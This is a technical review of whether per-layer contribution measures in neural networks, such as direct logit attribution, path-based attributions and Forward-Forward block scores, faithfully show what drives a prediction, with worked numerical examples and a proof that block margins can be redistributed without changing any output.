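# Whether per-layer contribution diagnostics in deep networks faithfully reflect what determines a prediction

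## What a per-layer contribution is and what would make it faithful

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an answer by passing it through a long series of layers. Most modern networks repeat the same small group of layers many times, and each repeat is called a block. In many of these networks, the final score of an answer is a sum with one term per block. Each term is called a per-layer contribution, and researchers take a large one as a sign that its block did much to produce the answer. The arithmetic is usually sound, but whether a contribution shows how the network reached its answer depends on what one means by a block having "mattered".

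### Blocks, scores and margins

A network that sorts inputs into classes gives each class a number, called the class score, and predicts the class with the highest score. Often a function called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, in which case the scores are called logits. The softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the prediction doesn't change. A language model also works this way, with a very large set of classes. Each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is a class, with a logit for being the next one in the text.

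The margin is the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the prediction matches the true label. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so a network's margins can grow or shrink a lot without changing its accuracy. When the true label matters, the useful quantity is the true-class margin, which is the true label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. It is negative when the network gets the example wrong.

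In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, the sum over layers arises because each layer adds the outputs of its two parts to a running vector, the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a language model behind a behavior, describes these as an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, followed by a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original input vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Multiplying the final vector by a matrix gives the logits, and because multiplication distributes over a sum, every layer has its own share of every logit, apart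 from a complication over normalization that the next section covers.

Networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, provide per-layer contributions directly, without any algebra. Each block trains on its own local objective and gives a score, called goodness, to an input paired with a candidate label. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (Yousefiramandi, 2026) studies networks that predict the label with the largest sum of block scores.

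Suppose a network of this kind has three blocks and scores three classes, A, B and C, on a single input:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Class B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Class C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| A minus B | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

A beats B by a margin of 1.0. The bottom row splits that margin by block. Block 1 puts A ahead by 1.5, block 2 gives the two classes the same score, and block 3 puts B ahead by 0.5. In one sense block 1 decided the answer, since its margin is larger than the total.

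### Faithful and plausible explanations

The claim "Block 1 decided it" explains a prediction, and the usual standard for such explanations is faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people.

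Their hypothetical example shows how far the two can diverge. A system explains a text model's answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection with anything the model computed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this kind of practical help as a separate quality, utility, alongside faithfulness and plausibility. Conversely, if a network solves a problem in a way no person would think of, a faithful account of it will look strange, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) notes.

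Human judgment therefore cannot test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could tell whether an explanation matched the model's inner process, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For example, a chart in which early blocks contribute little and late blocks contribute a lot fits the common picture of a network refining its answer step by step, but that fit is evidence only that the chart is plausible.

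Choosing a test of faithfulness is harder. Jacovi and Goldberg collected the assumptions behind existing tests, including one that bears directly on layers: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always agree. Per-layer contributions fail this test because two networks can have identical totals for every class but split them differently among their blocks. But the assumption is disputable, since two networks can reach the same answers through different internal computations, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. The test suits claims about why a class won much better than claims about where in the network its score arose.

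Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it will be wrong somewhere, and they asked instead for a measure of how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and inputs. For per-layer contributions, it also helps to separate the number from the claim based on it. It may be true by arithmetic that block 1 added 1.5 to A's lead over B, but the arithmetic alone does not support the claim that A won because of block 1, which is about what the network needed in order to give that answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, lists this mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made as one of four ways interpretability research goes wrong. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly distinguish dividing one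 prediction among input features from finding what would happen if a feature changed, and the same distinction applies to layers.

### Three questions about a layer

Someone who asks which block determined the prediction may want to know what each block added to the score, what would change if a block were missing, or what a block has learned that some other readout could use. These three questions have different answers in the three-block example.

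A block's direct contribution is what it added, which can be calculated from the table once a comparison is chosen. Block 2 supplied 1 of A's 3.5 points (29%), none of A's lead over B, and 0.8 of A's 2.0-point lead over C. All three figures are correct, but a chart that shows only one of them will make block 2 look useful or idle depending on which one it shows. All three also measure only direct effects. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that converting an internal vector straight into output scores leaves out whatever that vector does through later layers.

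The table is not enough to determine a block's total effect, which is what would change if the block were removed. The blocks run in sequence, so removing one changes the input to later blocks and can change their contributions. Subtracting the block's column from the totals ignores this. By subtraction, B would win by 2.0 to 1.5 without block 1, while A's margin would stay at 1.0 without block 2 and rise to 1.5 without block 3. But suppose that, with block 2 removed, block 3 gave A nothing and B 1.6, with its score for C unchanged. The totals would be 2.0 for A, 2.1 for B and 1.3 for C, and the network would answer B. Block 2 would then be necessary for the answer A, even though its block margin is exactly zero. Similarly, if removing block 1 made block 2 give A 2 points instead of 1, A would still win by 2.5 to 2.0, and the block with the largest contribution would be dispensable. The table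 can't rule out either case, so finding the total effect requires removing the block and rerunning the network.

Both cases have counterparts in trained language models. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares the fall in a logit after removing several components with the sum of their contributions. The ratio would equal 1 if the contributions simply added up, but the remaining components compensate for part of the loss because they compute something different once the others are gone. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in the other direction. Removing layer 16 of the language model OLMo cut accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets, and to the level of guessing on one set of science questions, even though the layer hardly matters by the common measure of how much it changes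 the direction of the vector passing through it. The researchers attribute this to later layers amplifying the small change that layer 16 makes. Like a direct contribution, the measure they criticize does not account for what later layers do with the change.

A removal test is also ambiguous, because there are several ways to remove a component. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts and measures how far the correct answer's lead over the alternative falls. Redundancy is a worse problem. Kadem and Zheng observe that if two components do the same job, removing either one changes little and removing both changes a lot, so the importance of each depends on whether the other is present.

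What a block has learned is a separate question, which even a full set of removal tests would not answer. On the example input, block 3 favors B, the losing class, but its internal vector may still contain enough information to separate A from B almost perfectly over thousands of inputs, even if the network's own scoring rule uses that information poorly. To find out, researchers fit a small new classifier, known as a probe, to the block's outputs on many labeled examples. Yousefiramandi does something similar after training, fitting a new readout to the frozen network and reporting its accuracy separately from that of the network's own summed scores.

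A successful probe shows that information is present, but high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses it, as *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes. Researchers often treat it as if it did. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) measured the gap between presence and use in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 80 layers. They had the model play both sides of research-planning conversations between people of four levels of expertise, none of whom stated their credentials, and looked for where the network represents a speaker's estimate of the partner's expertise. A probe did best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing. They then took the difference between the internal states for two conversations that differed only in one participant's expertise, added it at a chosen layer and let the rest of the network run. On a scale where 1 means that the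 whole difference reached the last layer, adding it at layer 8 scored 0.01 and adding it at layer 36 scored 0.86. By layer 40, the effect was above 0.9, but the probe had dropped to near chance. The study used one model and 28 machine-written conversations, so the particular layers may not carry over to other models.

The mismatch also appears in image models. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count simple shapes. In the last layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches containing objects, yet swapping in patch states from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on those patches, but the same swap changed the answer.

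Even the claim that a layer has learned something needs a comparison with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe detected the sentiment of film reviews, with better than trivial accuracy, in a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Almost any processing preserves some information about the input, and a probe can find it.

### Who uses layer diagnostics

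Which of these quantities a person needs depends on the purpose. Direct contributions are the natural starting point for explaining a single prediction because they add up to its score. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides the change in a next-token probability exactly among a transformer's layers, on the grounds that existing additive methods work in logits while people usually care about probabilities. Even an exact division of the score doesn't predict what removing a layer would do.

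People who train networks use layer diagnostics to find blocks that have stopped learning. Yousefiramandi tracks separation, which is a block's average goodness for the right label minus its average goodness for a hard wrong label, and offers the methods that raise it in late blocks as tools for debugging a network block by block. Low separation is a reason to look at the block's training signal, but it would take an experiment to find out whether fixing the block would raise accuracy.

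Engineers who want a smaller and faster model need to know which layers they can delete. *GradMAP* (2026) describes the common method, which is to score every layer for importance, remove those with the lowest scores, and optionally retrain the rest to recover accuracy. For this purpose, the total effect of removing a layer is what matters, and any other score is a proxy for it. Hinostroza and colleagues ranked the layers of LLaMA-3-8B by how much accuracy fell when each one was removed, and could then delete 22% of them while keeping accuracy above 75% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. This ranking requires a separate evaluation for every layer, which is why scores that need less compute remain popular.

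Knowledge editing, which changes a fact stored in a model's weights without retraining the model, fits none of the three questions well. Editors commonly choose a layer by causal tracing, a test that restores or replaces internal states to find where the model recalls the fact. According to *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), the resulting scores often correlate poorly with how well an edit at that layer works. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the correlation between tracing scores and editing success across layers was 0.98 for one model, LLaDA. For another, Dream, it was only 0.33, although three methods of locating the fact agreed closely. Edits to Dream worked well across a much broader range of layers than tracing identified. The study therefore chose its editing layers by trying edits at many positions and measuring the results.

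## How an output score is divided among layers

Each layer's contribution can be read directly from a Forward-Forward network, but researchers have to calculate it for a transformer, usually by measuring how far each layer's output points toward one answer rather than another. Other methods work backward from the output, using gradients or fixed rules for dividing the score. Most of these methods produce terms that sum to a score, but they treat normalization, starting points and negative terms differently, which can determine which layer looks most important.

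### Scores that are sums by design

In a Forward-Forward network with n blocks, the total score of a label y on an input x is

S(y) = g₁(x, y) + g₂(x, y) + … + gₙ(x, y)

where each g is one block's goodness for that pair. The network predicts the label with the largest S. The main networks that Yousefiramandi studies have four blocks, all with equal weight in the sum.

The division is exact because the layers' contributions sum to the network's output score. But the sum only accounts for the final addition, so earlier blocks get no credit for what they pass on to later ones.

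During training, a block's loss may use a different sum, which adds the block's own margin to a discounted total of the earlier blocks' margins. Yousefiramandi often multiplies that total by 0.7. If A is the true label, the block margins from the earlier table, 1.5, 0 and −0.5, give running totals of 1.5, 1.05 and 0.55. By that measure block 3 favors A, although its own scores favor B. At test time, the network adds each block's own scores once, without a discount, however it was trained.

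### Direct logit attribution

In a transformer, the usual method is direct logit attribution. It begins by writing the final state of the residual stream as a sum:

r = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Here e is the embedding, the vector that represents the current token at the start, while a and m are the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts. Before the network computes its logits, it normalizes r. Many current models divide r by the root mean square of its entries, written ρ, and multiply each entry by a learned gain. The output matrix holds one vector u for every word in the vocabulary. To compare a word y with a rival z, one multiplies the difference between their vectors by the gain, entry by entry, to get a readout direction w. The gap between the two logits is then

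logit(y) − logit(z) = (w·e + w·a₁ + w·m₁ + … + w·aₙ + w·mₙ) / ρ

Each term on the right, divided by ρ, is one part's direct contribution to y's lead over z. Attention's output is a sum over parallel units called heads, so the same formula can split a layer's contribution further.

The scale ρ complicates this division because it depends on every layer at once. Direct logit attribution measures ρ in the run being studied and then treats it as a constant. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the same step for LayerNorm, an older normalization that also subtracts the average entry. Holding the scale constant makes normalization linear without changing the computed result.

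*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the formula to Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 36 layers. Each prompt gave the model twelve labeled examples and a new item to label. On average, the correct label scored 0.68 higher than the alternative. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 to this lead, attention in the nine layers before them 0.14, and the late feed-forward parts −0.11. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the other label became correct, the original label's lead fell by 1.33, and attention in the last six layers accounted for 1.12 of that drop.

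The same study traces the answer to heads in the nine layers before the last six, even though the last six look decisive on these numbers. These heads collect information about the labels, and later components turn much of it into logits. Direct logit attribution credits whichever component wrote last, so it credits the later components for that information.

Other recent work uses the method as one measurement among several, or as a quick filter. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. The second layer's feed-forward part contributed strongly to the copy-last answer when one task dominated early training, but its contribution was near zero when the tasks were balanced throughout. Bruijns and colleagues also removed and patched components, because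 they could not tell from direct contributions how information had reached those components.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to find heads that favor a user's message over a conflicting system instruction, but leaves out normalization. Dropping ρ doesn't affect which of two contributions is larger, since both would be divided by the same number. Dropping the gain is riskier because it changes the readout direction. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes a similar simplification and defends it as an approximation, arguing that normalization in the models it studies acts almost like a single rescaling at each step.

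### What the fixed scale leaves out

A stream with two entries shows the problem. Suppose the margin is 10 times the first entry divided by the vector's length, which plays the role of ρ. Layer 1 writes (3, 0) and layer 2 writes (0, 4), so the final state is (3, 4), with length 5, and the margin is 6. Direct logit attribution assigns all 6 points to layer 1 and none to layer 2. But removing layer 2 would leave the state at (3, 0), with length 3, and raise the margin by 4, to 10.

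The opposite error, crediting a layer that does not change the margin, is also possible. If a third layer writes (3, 4), the same vector that the stream already holds, the state becomes (6, 8), with length 10, and the margin is still 6. Layer 3 nevertheless receives 3 of the 6 points.

If a layer's output were removed just before the readout and nothing else changed, fixed-scale contributions would correctly predict which answer scored highest but misstate the margin. Normalization divides all the logits by the same positive number, which cannot change their order unless the network adds a constant afterwards. In practice, removing a layer also changes the outputs of later layers, which is a separate and often larger source of error.

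Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, isolated the error caused by the fixed scale. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the head's direct contribution to the correct word's logit with its true direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final state and normalizing again. Across 1,000 passages, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the true effect. The researchers then replaced each normalization's changing scale with a fixed average, one at a time, while continuing to train the model. In the resulting model the difference was zero, which follows from the algebra.

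The 49% applies to single logits, and the error for a gap between two logits could be quite different. Mark Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* reports a typical logit of about −78 for the predicted word in GPT-2. If removing a head changes the scale by 1%, a logit of that size moves by about 0.8, regardless of what the head wrote. Logits of similar size for competing words move by nearly the same amount, so most of the shift would cancel in the gap between them.

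*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) addresses the undeserved credit in the second example. It studies VideoMamba, a video classifier that adds block outputs to a residual stream but uses a recurrent scan where a transformer would use attention. The projections of the block outputs on the classifier's readout direction sum exactly to the logit. But 32–44% of that direction pointed along the stream, where a small change alters only the vector's length and so does not affect the logit. *READ* therefore averages the logit's sensitivity over the step from the state before each block to the state after it. A block's credit then equals the change in the normalized score across the block. In the two-entry example, layer 3 would get 0 and layer 2 would get −4.

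Measuring the sensitivity once, at the final state, would take less computation but would not be accurate enough, because the blocks change the stream by large amounts. The median block moved it by 24% of its length, and the first block by 97%. However, the averaged credit depends on the order in which the layers write to the stream.

Holding the scale fixed can also affect the accuracy of methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of swapping one internal state for another. *AtP* (2024) finds that it helps when the two states have the same length or widely different directions, and mostly hurts when the states are close together. Swapping most single components changes the stream only slightly, so fixing the scale usually makes the estimates for them less accurate.

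### Following the score back through the network

Not every network ends in a simple sum. Path methods avoid the need for one by comparing the actual input x with a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and following the output as one turns gradually into the other. The best known is integrated gradients. With F as the network's output and α running from 0 to 1, the share of input feature i is

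IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to that feature at each point along the path, and the integral adds up these responses. The shares of all features sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended this to units inside the network. Their measure, conductance, counts only the part of each feature's share that flows through a given hidden unit h:

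Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ (∂F/∂h)(∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

The two gradients come from the chain rule, and the sum runs over the input features. To see why the path helps, suppose h = 2x and the output is h capped at 1. At x = 1, h is 2 and the output's gradient is zero, so the common shortcut of multiplying h by the gradient would give h no importance. But along the path from x = 0, h raises the output from 0 to 1, so h's conductance is 1.

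In a plain stack, where all information passes through each layer in turn, conductance is complete at every hidden layer, meaning that the conductances of the layer's units sum to F(x) − F(x′). These totals are equal by construction, so they provide no basis for ranking the layers. Conductance can still be used to compare units within a layer.

A residual network adds each block's output to a copy of the block's input. The block and the copy together account for the full score, but the block's share can be large or small, so blocks can be compared. These shares need not add up to the score, because influence that passes through two blocks counts toward both, while influence that bypasses every block is not counted for any of them.

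Layer-wise relevance propagation uses a sharing rule instead of a path. It treats the output score as an amount of "relevance" and passes it backward, one layer at a time. If unit i supplied zᵢⱼ of the input to unit j, then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Suppose a unit with relevance 6 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another. Dividing the 6 in proportion to these inputs gives the two units 4.5 and 1.5. If the second had supplied −1, the shares would be 9 and −3, which still add up to 6. Each step conserves relevance, so the layer totals in a plain stack are again all equal.

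Requiring the layers' contributions to add up to the output score is a weak constraint. Assigning the whole score to the last layer would satisfy it, and so would giving every layer an equal share regardless of what the layer computes. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* likewise describes its own decomposition as an accounting identity that does not test faithfulness.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that even two careful splits can disagree. In its example, a network multiplies the inputs 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, and a rule divides relevance equally between the two sides of every multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both splits add up to 24, and both networks compute the same function. Setting any one input to zero makes the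 output zero, so each input has a removal effect of 24, and the three effects sum to 72. Removal effects can therefore be accurate without adding up to the output, and a split that adds up may not give the removal effects.

Experiments on trained networks also separate the two properties. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters one at a time from an image classifier and compared each filter's importance score with the resulting fall in the predicted label's score. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation, which is not complete. They argue that this test favors gradient times activation because removing one filter is much like taking a gradient. Conductance did find filters that mattered, since removing an average of 3.7 of the highest-scoring ones changed the network's answer.

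Some recent methods deliberately give up completeness, so their contributions no longer add up exactly to the output score. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) start from the readout direction of the answer and carry it backward through the transformer, so that a component also gets credit for what later layers do with its output. Carrying the direction through the softmax in attention is unstable, so they use a step that breaks completeness to keep the result stable. They tested which input words mattered to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by blanking out either the highest-ranked words or all the others. On a set of factual statements, their method scored 28.1 on a combined measure, while integrated gradients scored 14.6 despite being complete. The test compared words rather than layers, but there is no obvious reason why completeness would be a better guide to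 faithfulness for layers.

### Choosing a target and a baseline

All these methods need a target, the quantity to be divided. If the target is a single logit, a layer that raises every word's logit by 5 is credited with 5 points, even though this shift leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The same layer gets no credit if the target is the gap between two logits. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) notes that this gap is the log-odds between the two words and is linear in the normalized final state, which is why it can also be written as a sum over layers. However, someone must choose the rival word, and that choice changed block 2's share in the three-block example.

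The choice of output score also affects removal tests. Oskin removed components and measured the fall in both the predicted word's logit and its margin over the strongest rival. In GPT-2, the two measures gave effects in opposite directions in up to 45% of cases. In the main model that Oskin trained, which has nearly the same architecture, the typical rate was 3%. A single logit that seems a safe target on one model can therefore fail on another.

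Probabilities add a further complication because they are not linear in the logits. Suppose there are two possible answers, and two layers each add 2 to the logit margin, which starts at zero. The probability of the favored answer rises from 50% to 88% and then to 98%. Whichever layer is added first gets 38 percentage points, and the other gets 10. Raising both contributions together along a straight path gives each layer 24. The split of the probability depends on the path, even though the network is the same and both layers contribute equally to the margin.

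Dividing a different output quantity can answer a different question. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, mostly divide the top logit of an image classifier, but also offer the sum of the few highest logits and the entropy of the output, which measures the network's uncertainty. A layer could greatly reduce this uncertainty without changing the predicted label.

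The baseline matters just as much. Integrated gradients divides F(x) − F(x′), the input's score minus the baseline's, so if the input scores 6 and the baseline scores 2, it divides 4 points. A different baseline changes the total and can change the ranking. Direct logit attribution compares each layer's output with a baseline of zero, though users rarely mention this. A layer that writes the same vector on every input therefore gets the same credit before normalization each time, even though that vector can't explain why two inputs get different answers.

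Such constant outputs can make up a large part of the total. Oskin split each component's activity into its average over many positions in the text and the deviation from that average. The average accounted for about three quarters of all contributions, positive and negative, in the main model, half in GPT-2 and a quarter in two other public models. In one model, four attention channels that added large constants at every position dominated the sum. One or two components seemed to account for a prediction when the constants were included, compared with 94 when they were removed.

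The results of tests that replace components also depend on the replacement used. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* kept 67 heads that earlier experiments had identified, along with the late feed-forward parts, and replaced the output of every other head at the final position with an average. When the averages came from ordinary text, the correct label's lead fell from 1.13 to −0.79 on one kind of prompt. Keeping a random set of heads gave −0.83, and keeping none gave −0.82, so the test could not distinguish the identified heads from a random set. With averages from closely matched prompts, a slightly larger set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the lead, and random sets preserved much less.

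### Terms that cancel

Contributions can be negative, which makes it hard to say what fraction of a score any part supplied. Suppose that seven components contribute 4, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3. The positive terms add up to 10 and the negative ones to −6, so the net score is 4. How many components does it take to account for 90% of the score? The answer depends on what the 90% refers to:

| Total used | Size | 90% of it | Components needed |
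|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 4 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Positive terms only | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Absolute values | 16 | 14.4 | 6 |

Oskin made this comparison on eighteen language models, six trained for the study and twelve public ones with up to 7 billion parameters. Each component was a single feed-forward unit or one channel of an attention head. The terms pushing against the predicted word totaled a median of seven times the net, so the terms in favor must have totaled about eight times the net. The prediction therefore depended on a small difference between two nearly equal totals.

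The count depends heavily on which total the components must reach. In the main model, which has 46,080 components, the median prediction needed 53 components to reach 90% of the net, 11,974 to reach 90% of the positive terms, and 23,971 to reach 90% of the absolute total. Across the public models, the net count ranged from 31 to 330 and the absolute count from about 3,300 to 210,000. The threshold matters much less, since moving it from 80% to 99% changed the net count by less than a factor of two. Counting whole attention heads instead of channels reduced the main model's net count from 53 to 24.

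Cancellation also depends on how finely one divides the network, because grouping components hides cancellation within each group. *READ* measures cancellation by dividing the absolute value of the net total by the sum of the terms' absolute values. The result is 1 when all terms have the same sign and approaches 0 when they cancel. The seven-component example scores 0.25. Seven units against and eight in favor would score about 0.07. The three groups of layers in the Qwen example, 0.66, 0.14 and −0.11, score 0.76, but their individual heads and units may cancel far more.

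A layer's total can therefore be small even when large contributions within it offset each other. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which splits each layer's contribution among interpretable features, the final layer added only 0.7 to a margin. Features related to checking and verification added 3.5 within that layer, but other features offset most of it. Melander and colleagues found a similar pattern in the early layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Channels that counted strongly for the answer at some places in the image tended to count strongly against it at others. This tendency was weaker in later layers.

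Whether it is right to divide by the net depends partly on what the opposing terms represent. Oskin argues that they are mostly a by-product of moving information through the network, rather than evidence against the predicted word. To test this, Oskin compared pairs of text positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different words. Each word therefore won at one position and lost at the other. If the model had parts dedicated to rejecting a particular word, the losing word should have faced unusually strong opposition. In the main model, opposition was about equally strong for every word, with negative terms coming to 0.96 times the positive ones for the losing word, 0.97 for another plausible word and 1.02 for a random word.

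This is good evidence that most of the opposing total is generic, but some opposition is specific and useful. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* identified 24 heads in Qwen3-4B-Base that push against labels the model has just seen, and found that they keep the model from favoring whichever label came last. Removing these heads raised the correct label's lead by 1.39 on new prompts, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22.

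A small net count means that the remaining components cancel one another, but it doesn't show what would happen if only some of them were missing. In the seven-component example, one component supplies the entire net score of 4 because the other six sum to zero. Removing only the three positive components among those six would bring the score to −2. Oskin's results for GPT-2 are consistent with this. Keeping only the components that reached 90% of the net, at the position of the prediction, preserved the answer half the time, compared with 4% for random sets of components.

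The net is also a poor divisor when it is close to zero, because small changes in it produce large changes in every share, and a negative net reverses the shares' signs. Oskin cites work by Chen and colleagues in which repeatedly dividing by net totals, layer after layer, made a ranking of components no better than chance. Oskin divides only once, at the output, which avoids this compounding, but the shares are still unstable when the net is small.

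For most purposes, the net count is a reasonable measure of how few components are enough to add up to the score, and the absolute count describes how much activity adds to or subtracts from it. Neither count measures how many components the network needs. A chart of layers avoids part of the problem if it shows the signed terms and their positive and negative totals instead of percentages. In the seven-component example, the largest term is 4, which is 100% of the net total but 25% of the absolute total.

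## When contributions can move between layers without changing any prediction

Even a chart of every signed term shows only one way to divide the totals. If a network predicts from a sum of block scores, one can raise some scores and lower others so that every class keeps its total. Such a change, called a redistribution, can make the chart of block contributions look very different without altering any prediction.

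### The proposition and its proof

Yousefiramandi proves this for a move between two blocks. Choose any two blocks, i and j, and any function q(x, y), which may take a different value for every input x and label y. Add q to block i's score and subtract it from block j's:

g′ᵢ(x, y) = gᵢ(x, y) + q(x, y)

g′ⱼ(x, y) = gⱼ(x, y) − q(x, y)

The other blocks keep their scores. In the new total for any label, q(x, y) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Every total is unchanged, and so is the label with the highest total.

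The move can still change the block margins. Block i's margin for a label y over a rival z, originally gᵢ(x, y) − gᵢ(x, z), grows by q(x, y) − q(x, z), and block j's margin shrinks by the same amount. Since q is arbitrary, block i's margin can take any value. If q is the same for both labels, the blocks' shares of each score change but their margins do not.

In the three-block example, moving 1.5 points of A's score from block 1 to block 3 gives this table:

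| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Class B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Class C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| A minus B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A minus C | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The margins for A over B in blocks 1, 2 and 3 were 1.5, 0 and −0.5 before the move, and are 0, 0 and 1.0 after it. Block 1 had looked decisive, but it now gives A and B the same score. A's entire lead now comes from block 3, which had put B ahead. Block 1's margin for A over C also changed, from 1 to −0.5.

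A redistribution can involve any number of blocks. If rₖ(x, y) is the change to block k's score, every total stays the same as long as r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = 0 for each label. Two-block moves can produce any such change, because each move can add rₖ to one of the earlier blocks and subtract it from the last block. Predictions stay the same even if the changes don't sum to zero, as long as they add up to the same amount for every label on a given input, because the gaps between the totals don't change.

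Many different sets of block scores can therefore give the same totals. One of Yousefiramandi's test sets is CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 classes. For each image, a network with four blocks produces 400 block scores but only 100 totals, so 300 of the scores could be chosen freely and the other 100 adjusted to keep every total the same.

Yousefiramandi also checked the arithmetic on a trained CIFAR-100 network by dividing its goodness sums differently among the four blocks. The deepest block's share rose from 14% to 98%, and none of the 10,000 test predictions changed. Because the sums stayed the same, only rounding error could have changed a prediction, so the check is not evidence about how trained networks behave. It does show how little the predictions constrain the shares. The predictions are guaranteed to stay the same only if the sums do. Retraining a network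 with a different objective changes the sums as well as the shares, and Yousefiramandi's retrained networks disagree on many test images.

### What the outputs leave open

Yousefiramandi concludes that block margins are not identifiable from the summed predictions alone. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain identifiability in general terms. They call all the hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart an equivalence class, and evidence can identify a quantity only if that quantity has the same value throughout the equivalence class. For someone who sees only a network's total score for each output class, every redistribution of its block scores belongs to the same equivalence class. The totals therefore identify A's lead over B, which is 1.0 in every redistribution, but not block 1's margin, which can take any value.

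Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that being able to predict a model's outputs is necessary but not sufficient for a user to understand it. A user could predict every answer of the three-block network without knowing which of the two tables described it.

However, the outputs are rarely the only evidence. Anyone who can run a Forward-Forward network and inspect it can read each block's score directly instead of inferring it. The proposition limits what can be concluded about accuracy from block margins, or about block margins from accuracy. For example, low separation in the last block does not show that the block is reducing the network's accuracy. Adding 3 points to the last block's score for the true label of each example, and subtracting 3 from the first block's, would raise the last block's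 separation by 3 without changing accuracy. For the same reason, steady accuracy does not show that the blocks still contribute what they used to.

Some inferences remain valid because they use all the blocks together. Block margins add up to the total margin, so if every block scores the right label above every rival, the network answers correctly. If the network answers wrongly, at least one block did not score the right label above the label the network chose. Block margins and accuracy may also rise and fall together in practice, for example if a fault in training damages both, but the additivity of the scores does not guarantee this.

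Block scores can still be meaningful under the proposition, because the invariance holds only when all the blocks are added up with equal weight. If the sum stops early, moving contributions between blocks can change which answer leads. In the original example, A leads after block 1 with 2 points, against 1 for C and 0.5 for B. After the move, C leads at that stage with 1 point, against 0.5 each for A and B. After two blocks, A leads by 1.5 points in the original, but A and B are tied at 1.5 points each after the move. The two versions agree on the answer only once the scores from block 3 are included.

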